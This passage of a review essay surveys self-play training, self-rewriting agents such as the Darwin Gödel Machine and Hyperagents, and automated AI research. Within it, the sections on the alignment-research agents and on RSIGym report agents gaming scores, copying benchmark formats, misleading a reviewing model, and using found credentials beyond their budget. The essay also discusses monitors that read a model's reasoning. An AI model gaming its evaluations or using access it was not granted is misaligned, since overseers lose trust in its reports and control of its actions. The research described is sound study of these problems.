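Showing the proposer the unproved targets seems to have mattered more. When the team removed both the targets and the Guide, the proposer still wrote many difficult theorems, but the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The full system levelled off about 7% higher than that baseline. It also proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never proved, though it had made about twice as many attempts by then.

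Training the proposer also helped. When the proposer was fixed, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote, and fewer of them were useful for training. The solver's training can also stop the proposer from learning. When the solver was trained with CISPO, a group-scored method, its attempts became so uniform that it proved most theorems either every time or never, which left the proposer with almost no reward.

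After 200 rounds, the 7B model had proved more of the targets than a 671B model from the same family did with four tries at each. But the 7B model's total includes any target it proved in any round, and it had about 1,600 tries at each one while training on its successes. The larger model had no such practice. The comparison shows that a small model can keep making progress on a fixed set of problems for a long time, but not that the 7B model became the better prover in general.

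The system also relied heavily on outside help. People supplied the targets, and other models filtered out the easy and faulty ones. The researchers developed the Guide's rules from a long trial run, in which they read the proposer's theorems, identified flaws and told the Guide to mark down theorems that had them. If the proposer found another way to write difficult but useless theorems, someone might have to notice and revise the rules. Self-Guided Self-Play therefore does more to prevent stalling than to solve the cold start, because an agent with no tasks has no unproved targets to show its proposer.

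### Comparing the remedies

Another approach is to tell the proposer which skills to combine. *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of programming skills that a language model extracted from existing problems. OpenAI's o4-mini writes tasks that combine these skills in new ways, or makes an existing task harder by changing a specific feature, such as input size. Over three rounds, a 4B Qwen model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 39.1 to 45.2. Three rounds are too few to show that the gains would last, and the method depends on a capable outside model.

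A larger model might also restart progress, because it can find patterns in data that look random to a smaller one. Liu and colleagues argue that a model's size and the computation it uses to answer should grow during training. But in their own measurements, the learnable information in the data rose at first and then fell as the solver grew, which they attribute to larger models memorising the data. Making only the proposer larger doesn't seem to help much. In Dineen and colleagues' experiments without blocked vocabulary, a 4B solver averaged 38.8 with an 8B proposer and 38.3 with a 4B one.

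Adding new material directly addresses the finite supply of material. SPICE uses passages from documents, while Wang and colleagues added questions from public mathematics collections after training had stalled, choosing ones that differed from recent practice and resembled those the model was getting wrong. The model's average mathematics score rose from 53.6 to 55.7, even though it had to work out and check the answers itself. So new questions supplied without answers can be enough to restart some progress.

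A fixed collection will also run out eventually. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent search for new material based on its failures. This would suit an agent in Celestia, which could look up eclipses in the manual after failing to find an eclipse. They acknowledge that this approach also requires the agent to recognise what it doesn't know.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Outside input | Evidence |
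|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering past tasks and comparing the skills they use (R-Diverse) | Translating each question into code and comparing it with earlier ones | Two other pretrained models | Higher peak, but a decline in a 15-round run |
| Blocking random words | Almost none | None | 4.4 points at 8B, mixed results at 4B |
| Combining listed skills | Writing and testing many candidate tasks | A capable proposer and a set of existing problems | Gains over three rounds |
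| Unsolved targets and a Guide | Scoring every new theorem | 3,323 targets and rules tuned by people | Progress over about 200 rounds |
| Larger models | More computation in every round | Usually another pretrained model | Little direct evidence |
| New documents or questions | Finding and selecting the material | The material itself | 2.1 points after a stall |
| Stopping when new data repeats the old | About 2% more computation per round for an 8B model | A small pretrained model | Avoids most of the decline but adds no new gains |

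## Agents that rewrite their own programs

When self-play stalled, researchers had to find out why and redesign the training. An agent that can edit its own program could do some of that redesign itself. Most such agents edit only the scaffold, not the model's weights, though a few can also edit the procedure that produces the edits. All of them need a way to decide whether a new version is better than the old one.

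### The Gödel machine

The strictest test of a change is a proof that it will help, which is what Schmidhuber (2003) required in *Gödel Machines*. This theoretical machine runs two programs. The first acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The second, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the current program and go on searching)

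Here u is the utility function, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side covers every rewrite the machine might find if it waits. If a small improvement now would prevent a much larger one next week, the inequality is false and a sound proof searcher can't prove it. Schmidhuber shows that, in this sense, every change the machine makes is the best one available to it, provided its axioms are consistent.

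Some of these proofs may be easy. For example, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is almost certainly worth the brief time the change takes, and the machine can prove this without calculating the exact utility of making or skipping the change. Other improvements are out of reach because the machine has to pass up any it can't prove worthwhile, however good. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms of this kind that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

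A Gödel machine needs no practice tasks and no record of its failures, which makes it look like a complete answer to the cold-start problem. But it does need the following before its first step:

- a utility function
- axioms describing its hardware, its own initial code, the costs and rewards of its actions, and whatever is known about its environment
- the usual axioms and rules of logic, arithmetic and probability
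- a first program for acting in the world
- a first proof searcher

Before such a machine could use Celestia on its own, somebody would have to write a utility function that defines, in formal logic, good use of an astronomy program. The machine could later replace even this function, but only if the new one were provably better by the standard of the old one. Whoever wrote the first version would therefore influence all the later ones.

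The proof is the bigger practical obstacle. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that nobody can prove in advance whether a change will help an agent built on a language model. A new testing tool designed for one setting, for example, may confuse the agent in another. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible Gödel machine until capable language-model agents arrived, and later designs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proof with an experiment.

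### Replacing proof with testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains only one. That agent is a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round works as follows:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a benchmark task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
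3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest candidates on SWE-bench go on to 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The rule in the first step gives each agent a weight, and its chance of selection is its share of the total:

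weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working offspring)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.10 (0.5 × 0.2). One that solves only 20% but has no offspring gets about 0.047, so the system still picks it about half as often as the first.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. SWE-bench is now saturated, so these figures are mainly useful for comparing the first agent with the best later one. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added tools to view part of a file and replace a single passage. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

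Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of tasks, on which the first agent scored 14.0%:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

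When the first agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. The full system gained 30 points, so only 11 came from agents becoming better at programming, and therefore at modifying themselves. Keeping weaker agents mattered about as much. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a system that always built on the current best agent would probably have abandoned them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, extends this approach by guiding its search with a measure of an agent's whole line of descendants. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3, so differences of ten points are probably not just luck.

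The improvements didn't always carry over to another model. The scaffold from the SWE-bench run raised the score from 19.0% to 59.5% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced 3.5. The scaffold from the Polyglot run, which had used OpenAI's o3-mini for the tests, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

The system could rewrite an agent's tools, prompts and workflow, but people had fixed nearly everything that guided the rewriting. They chose the benchmark and the selection rule. They also wrote o1's instructions for reading failures, in which they explained how the agent's code is organised, asked for exactly one improvement, and advised against tools that suit only one project. The agent did not diagnose its own weak points, although Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental reason why it couldn't. They used o1 for this because it reasoned better than the other models they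 could get.

The instructions to o1 also included the benchmark's hidden tests, so an agent could in principle have raised its score by building the answers into its own code. The team read the logs and changes and found no sign of this.

### Choosing what "better" means

At about the same time, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a system in which the best agent so far always makes the next change. They wanted agents to be quick and cheap as well as accurate, so they defined "best" with a formula for each task:

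utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

Costs above $10 count as $10, and an agent that reaches the time limit loses half its utility. An agent that solves a task for $2 in two minutes gets 0.5 for the solution, 0.2 for cost and 0.15 for time, or 0.85 in total. An agent that solves the task for $10 just before time runs out gets about 0.5, and so does one that gives up immediately and spends nothing. Robeyns and colleagues don't report any agent learning to give up.

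Over 15 rounds costing about $7,000, the score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a high of 53%. Progress was uneven, and the score fell to 27% just before it peaked. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early gain to faster and cheaper editing, which mattered a lot because each task had a five-minute limit.

The agent hardly improved on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It averaged 76% at the start, while o3-mini, the model it used for hard reasoning, alone scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science. A scaffold can add little to a model that already does well without one, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the additions interrupted the model's own reasoning.

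They also had trouble getting good ideas from the agent. It often followed an early proposal, such as storing the contents of open files, with a series of variations on it. Each bad idea led to a long editing session and then an even more expensive round of testing.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine is tested on programming tasks and also improves itself by programming, so getting better at the tasks helps it rewrite its own code. If its task were to review scientific papers, becoming a better reviewer wouldn't make it better at rewriting its code. *Hyperagents*, which first appeared in March 2026, tries to remove this dependence by putting two agents into one editable program. A task agent does the assigned task, and a meta agent rewrites the program, including its own part.

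The starting program is very small. The task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the response. The meta agent has tools for running commands and editing files, and its only instruction is to modify any part of the code. It can read the earlier results and the number of rounds remaining, but it has no guidance on how to interpret a failure.

The researchers ran the system for 100 rounds on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it wrote a reward function, and a simulated four-legged robot then trained on that function. The agent practised on making the robot walk forward, and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median test scores over five runs:

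| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| First meta agent makes all the changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Each new agent replaces the last, with no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions rewritten for each domain | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the format the scorer expected, so its score didn't measure how well the model judges papers. Correctly formatted random guesses between "accept" and "reject" would score about 0.5. A better comparison is an existing human-designed reviewing agent, which scored 0.630. The full system scored higher, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.590 to 0.750, includes 0.630.

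The robot result is easier to interpret. The version with rewritten instructions scored 0.348, the same as a reward that directly measured body height, and often produced robots that stood tall instead of jumping. The full system nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump. This suggests that the agent can work in a new domain without someone rewriting its instructions. The experiment doesn't show that an editable procedure beats a good human-written one, because the full system's advantage over the version with rewritten instructions wasn't statistically significant in either domain.

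Many of the system's changes were to how it tracked its own work. It wrote code to record scores across rounds and kept notes on what had gone wrong. According to one note, the latest reviewer accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52%, apparently because the previous change had overcorrected for harshness. The agent then wrote stricter criteria for rejection. Researchers did this kind of tracking themselves in Absolute Zero.

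### Whether the skill carries over

To test whether the meta agents had learned something general, the researchers moved them to a new domain, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to improve a task agent. In the median run, neither the original meta agent nor agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine with rewritten instructions made any progress. Meta agents from the paper and robot runs raised the grading score from 0.0 to 0.630.

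Most of the benefit came from the meta agent. Moving only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for moving only the task agent. This is the best evidence in these experiments that an agent can learn a transferable skill of improving agents. However, a formatting failure again caused the starting score of zero, so part of the skill may be checking the results and fixing the output first.

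The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, the system reached 0.640 when it started from the transferred agents and 0.610 when it started from the original one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Earlier experience seems to have sped up early improvement more than it raised the final score.

The agent couldn't change the underlying model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. The researchers fixed these partly so that the agent couldn't raise its score by tampering with the evaluation.

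### When the model judges and trains itself

The systems so far get their scores from a benchmark, a simulator or a record of human decisions. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MASS, a method for improving a model at open-ended research, where no such score may be available. A 27B Qwen model proposes ways of working, carries them out, judges the results and then trains on them.

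The model first writes a workflow, a text that divides a task among several copies of itself. For a finance project, one copy might prepare the data, another look for trading signals, and a third test them on past prices. The workflow specifies each copy's role, the order of the work and what each copy must report. The copies do the task, and the model compares the result with the best one so far. It then revises the workflow based on its own comments and repeats the process.

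The second stage changes the model's weights. The model runs the best workflow 18 times on each task, compares the results in pairs and ranks them. It then trains on the top 15 records, with the workflow removed from the main prompt, so that it learns to organise the work without instructions. The trained model takes over all the roles in the next cycle.

Lee and colleagues ran two cycles, with eight research tasks contributing training data. On three other tasks, outside judges preferred the trained model's work to the original's 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. These judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, took no part in the training. Public benchmarks gave a more mixed picture:

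| Benchmark | Before | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench (machine-learning research, out of 10) | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (research projects, out of 1) | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific programming) | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| DSBench (data modelling, out of 1) | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.6% | 61.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.5% | 35.2% |

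The largest gain was on MLR-Bench, where the model finished 50 of 60 papers, up from 31. A missing paper scored zero, and the average score of the finished papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88. The model never delegated work to copies of itself on this benchmark, so the teamwork it had practised can't directly explain the gain.

On the team's own tasks, delegation rose from 1 of 110 attempts to 87. But the original model could already delegate when told to. The model from the first cycle won 62.4% of comparisons with the original, but only 53.5% when both received a general instruction to organise a team. The training seems to have taught the model to use an ability it already had, as may also have happened in Absolute Zero.

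The self-judging worked better than the failures of agreement rewards might suggest. Before training, the model's verdicts matched the outside judges' 73% of the time. This rose to 93% after two cycles, even though none of the training examples involved judging. Two cycles are too few, though, to rule out the kind of decline that appeared in longer self-play runs. In a separate experiment, replacing only the judge with GPT-5.5 sped up the search for good workflows less than replacing both the judge and the proposer, so proposing better workflows was apparently the main bottleneck.

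MASS still didn't choose its own tasks. GPT-5.5 wrote tasks for it in three fields. The researchers supplied detailed rules for delegating and checking work, and told the model to focus on how its copies exchange information.

### A simple program still needs a score

The starting agent in Hyperagents shows that an agent's program can be almost empty, as long as the model inside it can already write code. Doing without a score is harder, and the reduced versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine show roughly how much harder. In the version that always modified the newest working agent, a new agent only had to run and still be able to edit code, which an agent at a cold start could check for itself. That version gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, even though o1 still read its benchmark failures and suggested changes. The version that always modified the best-scoring agent gained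 about 20 points on SWE-bench and about 16 on Polyglot.

An agent in Celestia could likewise rewrite the code that carries out its clicks and confirm that the new version still clicks, but it couldn't confirm that the new version was better. MASS suggests that a capable model might judge this by comparing two attempts at a task, but the agent would still need a task, such as finding an eclipse.

Robeyns and colleagues came closest to having the agent supply its own tests. They prompted their coding agent to build two of the benchmarks it then used to measure itself. In one, it had to reproduce a real edit from a project's history, so the programmers who made the edit had already supplied the answer. In the other, it had to find where a piece of code was defined, but some definitions were in libraries that weren't installed. Scores on that benchmark stayed low, which Robeyns and colleagues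 attribute to the faulty tasks.

*Hyperagents* suggests that future systems could generate their own tasks and adapt their own evaluation. Such an agent could raise its score by making the tests easier. A rule like the Gödel machine's would offer some protection, because the agent could adopt a new standard only if it were better according to the old one.

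## Who chooses the question in automated AI research

An agent that edits its own scaffold improves only itself. AI companies now run agents in a much larger cycle, where the task is to improve the next generation of models and one attempt can be a whole research project. So far, people have nearly always chosen the question each project tries to answer.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, separates three levels of work, based on what the company asks of its employees as they gain experience:

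| Level | Anthropic's example | What is already settled | What the worker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a set task | Fix an export button that doesn't work | The goal and most of the method | The details |
| Designing an approach | Find out why the network slows down under heavy load | The goal | How to reach it |
| Choosing the goal | Decide what the team should build next quarter | A broad purpose | Which problem to work on |

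Nearly all the evidence about automated research concerns the first two levels.

### What Anthropic measured

For the first level, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how slow the code was to begin with, so real training runs won't become 52 times faster. But the comparison between models and people on the same code is fair.

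For the second level, the essay describes a project from April 2026, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report in full. Claude agents had to find a way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between them in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

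The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. People chose the problem and the scoring. This was a large contribution because the scoring's floor and ceiling let an agent measure its progress after each experiment.

Anthropic also reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer gave no clear specification. That rate was up 50 percentage points in six months, and another Claude judged the results. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to trace the problem to a single debugging setting. Claude had to work out how to investigate, but the crash was obviously worth fixing.

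Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research judgement. The company picked 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 in which a researcher investigating a problem with Claude took an unhelpful direction. Various models were given the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, with access to the rest of the session, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

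The researcher was already making a mistake at each of these moments, so 64% is not a general rate of beating researchers. Anthropic says this clearly, and reports in a footnote that models won only about 20% of the time at another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong. At these rates, a model would have the better idea more than half the time only if researchers were making a mistake at more than about two thirds of such moments. This threshold is rough because the 20% isn't for Mythos Preview alone. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence because it compares models on the same moments. But even a perfect score would show skill only at the second level, since the researcher had already decided what the session was about.

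### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of work. People set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

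By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a list of research tasks from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the findings. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output, although every category had grown since January.

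This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. "Stop this project and try the other one" is only eight words but might redirect a month of work, while the code for the other project takes thousands. Decisions would therefore make up a small share of tokens even if agents made many of them. OpenAI's direct statement that people still make these decisions is more informative.

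OpenAI also counted how often people intervened. Over six months, they did so at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so a success rate for agents at this level often includes some human help. The figure doesn't show who designed the approach, because an intervention could be a small correction or a change of plan.

### A model that trains a stronger one

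*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents could do research on alignment, the problem of getting models to behave as intended. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and privacy violations. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the behaviour out of a small model.

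Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received a score from three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. They couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities. For each of the ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

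The team compared these methods with 30 proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method won every time. But each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after testing it, whereas the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception, while the average human proposal closed 20%. Claude's lead over the best human proposal on deception was much smaller, at about 20%.

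In another experiment, agents started from one of the researchers' ideas in 30 runs and chose their own in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so for problems like these, an agent may not need an expert to tell it which method to try. The experiment doesn't show that agents can also do without people choosing the problem, because people had selected the behaviour to fix and the benchmarks for every run.

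The team then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The early Opus was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to 156 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't change the training method. It had to improve all ten of the early Opus's behaviours together, as measured by Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

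In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calculates that this is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That comparison probably overstates Sonnet 5's advantage, because Sonnet 5 was working directly towards the Petri score, while the normal procedure presumably has to achieve many things that Petri doesn't measure. The team didn't test whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

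In the ten-behaviour study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent tested the same model again to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10, it made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8, it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals (a few attempts involved more than one of these). None of these attempts became a method that the team reported. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but doesn't assume that future models will do so.

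Chen, Wen and Kirchner identify a limit that matters more for the choice of question. A new or very rare kind of bad behaviour has no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to measure their progress against. Someone would first have to notice the behaviour and decide it was a problem.

### Outside tests with a score

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, gave six models the job of improving a separate 35B model. For each of five benchmarks, the agent had $500 to spend on training and testing, and could change the training data, the training settings and the scaffold. The results for Claude Opus 5, which did best overall, were as follows:

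| Benchmark | Before | After | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 17.7% | 50.3% | 40% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 10.5% | 27.0% | 18% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 31.7% | 97.8% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 51.3% | 83.3% | 66% |
| SkillsBench (science, office and finance tasks) | 1.7% | 21.2% | 20% |

The six agents improved the target in 29 of 30 runs. The agents could test on the same tasks that produced the final scores, so the gains may be somewhat larger than on new tasks. The agents also had to decide what was holding the model back, and their best answer was often the scaffold. In eight of ten comparisons, the version with more training did worse than the one with less.

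In another run, Qwen3.8-27B was both the researcher and the model to be improved. It tested several versions of itself on six SkillsBench tasks and chose one trained on 472 examples, which raised the score from 0.58 to 0.75. On all 37 tasks, however, that version scored 0.5626, slightly below the original's 0.5666. Qwen managed the whole procedure of training, comparing and submitting, but six tasks were too few to tell a real improvement from luck. This was a single run with a fairly small model, so it is weak evidence of what a stronger model would do with its own weights.

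Even in the successful runs, Meng and colleagues did not test whether an improved system would be better at the next round of research. They also excluded one Opus 5 run because the agent had found credentials that let it use other models without drawing on its budget.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest tasks a model can complete at least half the time, judged by how long they take a person. Anthropic's essay cites METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, which was at least 16 hours and near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. About a year earlier, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had managed about an hour and a half. Here too, the models worked on tasks that someone else had set.

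### An open question without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent research questions chosen by humans but no score to optimize. The questions were the main ones from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing to write a paper on each. The original authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and they reviewed the results.

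Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. They began with good ideas, similar to those the authors had started with, but dropped them, the most ambitious first, after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

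The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of looking for a better approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

People gave these agents a question and let them choose how to answer it, as in the weak-to-strong study. The results may differ partly because the problems differ, but a score would have helped with the decisions that went wrong. An agent with a score can see that an abandoned idea was doing better than its replacement. Without one, it has to judge whether a test failed because the idea was wrong or only because the test was flawed.

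There are good reasons not to read too much into two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already spent months on their own answers. Opus 4.8 is no longer among the strongest models, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also acknowledges that two of its co-authors are known for a particular position on self-improvement, and says they recruited collaborators who didn't all share it. I don't think these reservations excuse the two papers' faults, but they make it hard to say how a current model would perform.

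### Judging a direction and coming up with one

If people stopped choosing the questions, an agent would need, at a minimum, to come up with research directions and judge whether they were any good.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge if planned experiments could properly test a hypothesis. It gave 12 models 1,099 research proposals, drawn from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with the results removed. It took the correct answers from the conference reviewers' soundness scores and excluded papers with middling scores or too much disagreement among reviewers.

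On average, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. If half of all proposals were sound, about 55% of the approved ones would be, only slightly better than the 50% from approving everything. A stricter prompt, which told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, cut the approval rate to 19.9% for weak proposals and 36.2% for sound ones. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best, rejecting 72% of the weak proposals and approving 66% of the sound ones.

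The reviewers had seen the finished papers, including the results, so some of their scores may reflect things that weren't in the proposals. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals using the same information the models had. By these researchers' standard, the models still approved 64.8% of the weak proposals. All the models date from early 2026 or before. Newer ones may well do better, and we could find out by running the same test again.

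It is much less clear how to test whether an agent can come up with the right questions. SoundnessBench deliberately ignores whether a proposal is new or important, so a flawless plan to study an unimportant question would pass. Giving the agent a list of proposals also completes part of the task for it, because it never has to think of anything that isn't on the list.

In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues argue that generating directions also includes noticing when a question is no longer worth asking. Suppose an agent is trying to raise a model's score on SWE-bench. It could choose sound experiments, check them honestly and keep making small gains long after the benchmark had stopped distinguishing between good models. It could not tell from its scores that it should move on. People can detect a collapse in self-play by checking the answers or the variety of tasks, but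 those checks could miss this problem because the answers would be right and the tasks could be varied.

A-Evolve-Training could detect that its development score had become misleading because it had an external measure to compare the score with. Detecting that the external measure had also stopped being useful is a related but harder problem, because the system would have needed some information about what the measure was for.

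Agents may also inherit a narrow view of possible research directions. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used a single published technique. When the team required agents to pass a novelty check, the agents came up with more unusual methods. On Petri, the winning method was then much better for one behaviour but worse for another, so novelty did not reliably improve results.

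Choosing a research question can look easier than it is when the problem is already famous. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. The prompt contained no special expertise, but METR points out that generic prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing a problem. Mathematicians had spent more than a century establishing that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving. An agent deciding what to study in a new area would have no list of recognized problems to draw on.

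### Is research taste one more skill?

"Research taste" is the ability to tell which problems matter and which approaches are dead ends. Anthropic suggests that models may be bad at it for a while and then become good at it, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The rise from 51% to 64% in the next-step test is an early sign of this. Anthropic also points out that major new ideas are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On that view, agents might not need especially good taste to automate most of the work.

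How much this would speed up research depends on what is left for people. If agents do a fraction a of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

By Amdahl's law, the part of research that agents can't speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. If agents do 95% of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole becomes about 17 times faster. If they do only half of it at that speed, research becomes only about twice as fast. Anthropic imagines people spending their time on a single-digit percentage of the work. AI as Normal Technology, by contrast, doubts that progress on easily checked tasks will lead to broad self-improvement, and expects further bottlenecks. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research. Knowing that would probably do the most to settle the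 disagreement.

The opposing view is that taste can't be treated like other skills, because an agent can't practise it without some standard of what is worth doing. Chen and colleagues say that recognising a bad objective requires a view from outside the cycle's own criteria, which a closed cycle doesn't have. They mention one attempt at a mathematical standard, which treats a task as interesting if it is likely to help the learner compress what it knows in future. This could help an agent find problems it can learn from, but it wouldn't settle whether the agent should spend a year studying deception or making training cheaper.

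I think both views are partly right. Much of taste is prediction, such as guessing that a result won't hold up or that an approach will fail, and there seems to be no reason models can't learn this from enough examples. Anthropic's test already uses how a session ended to decide which suggestion was better. But that works because the researcher and the model had the same goal for the session. Two researchers could agree about what every project would discover and still disagree about which one to fund, because they care about different results. An agent could learn to predict either researcher's choice, but someone would have to tell it whose choice to predict.

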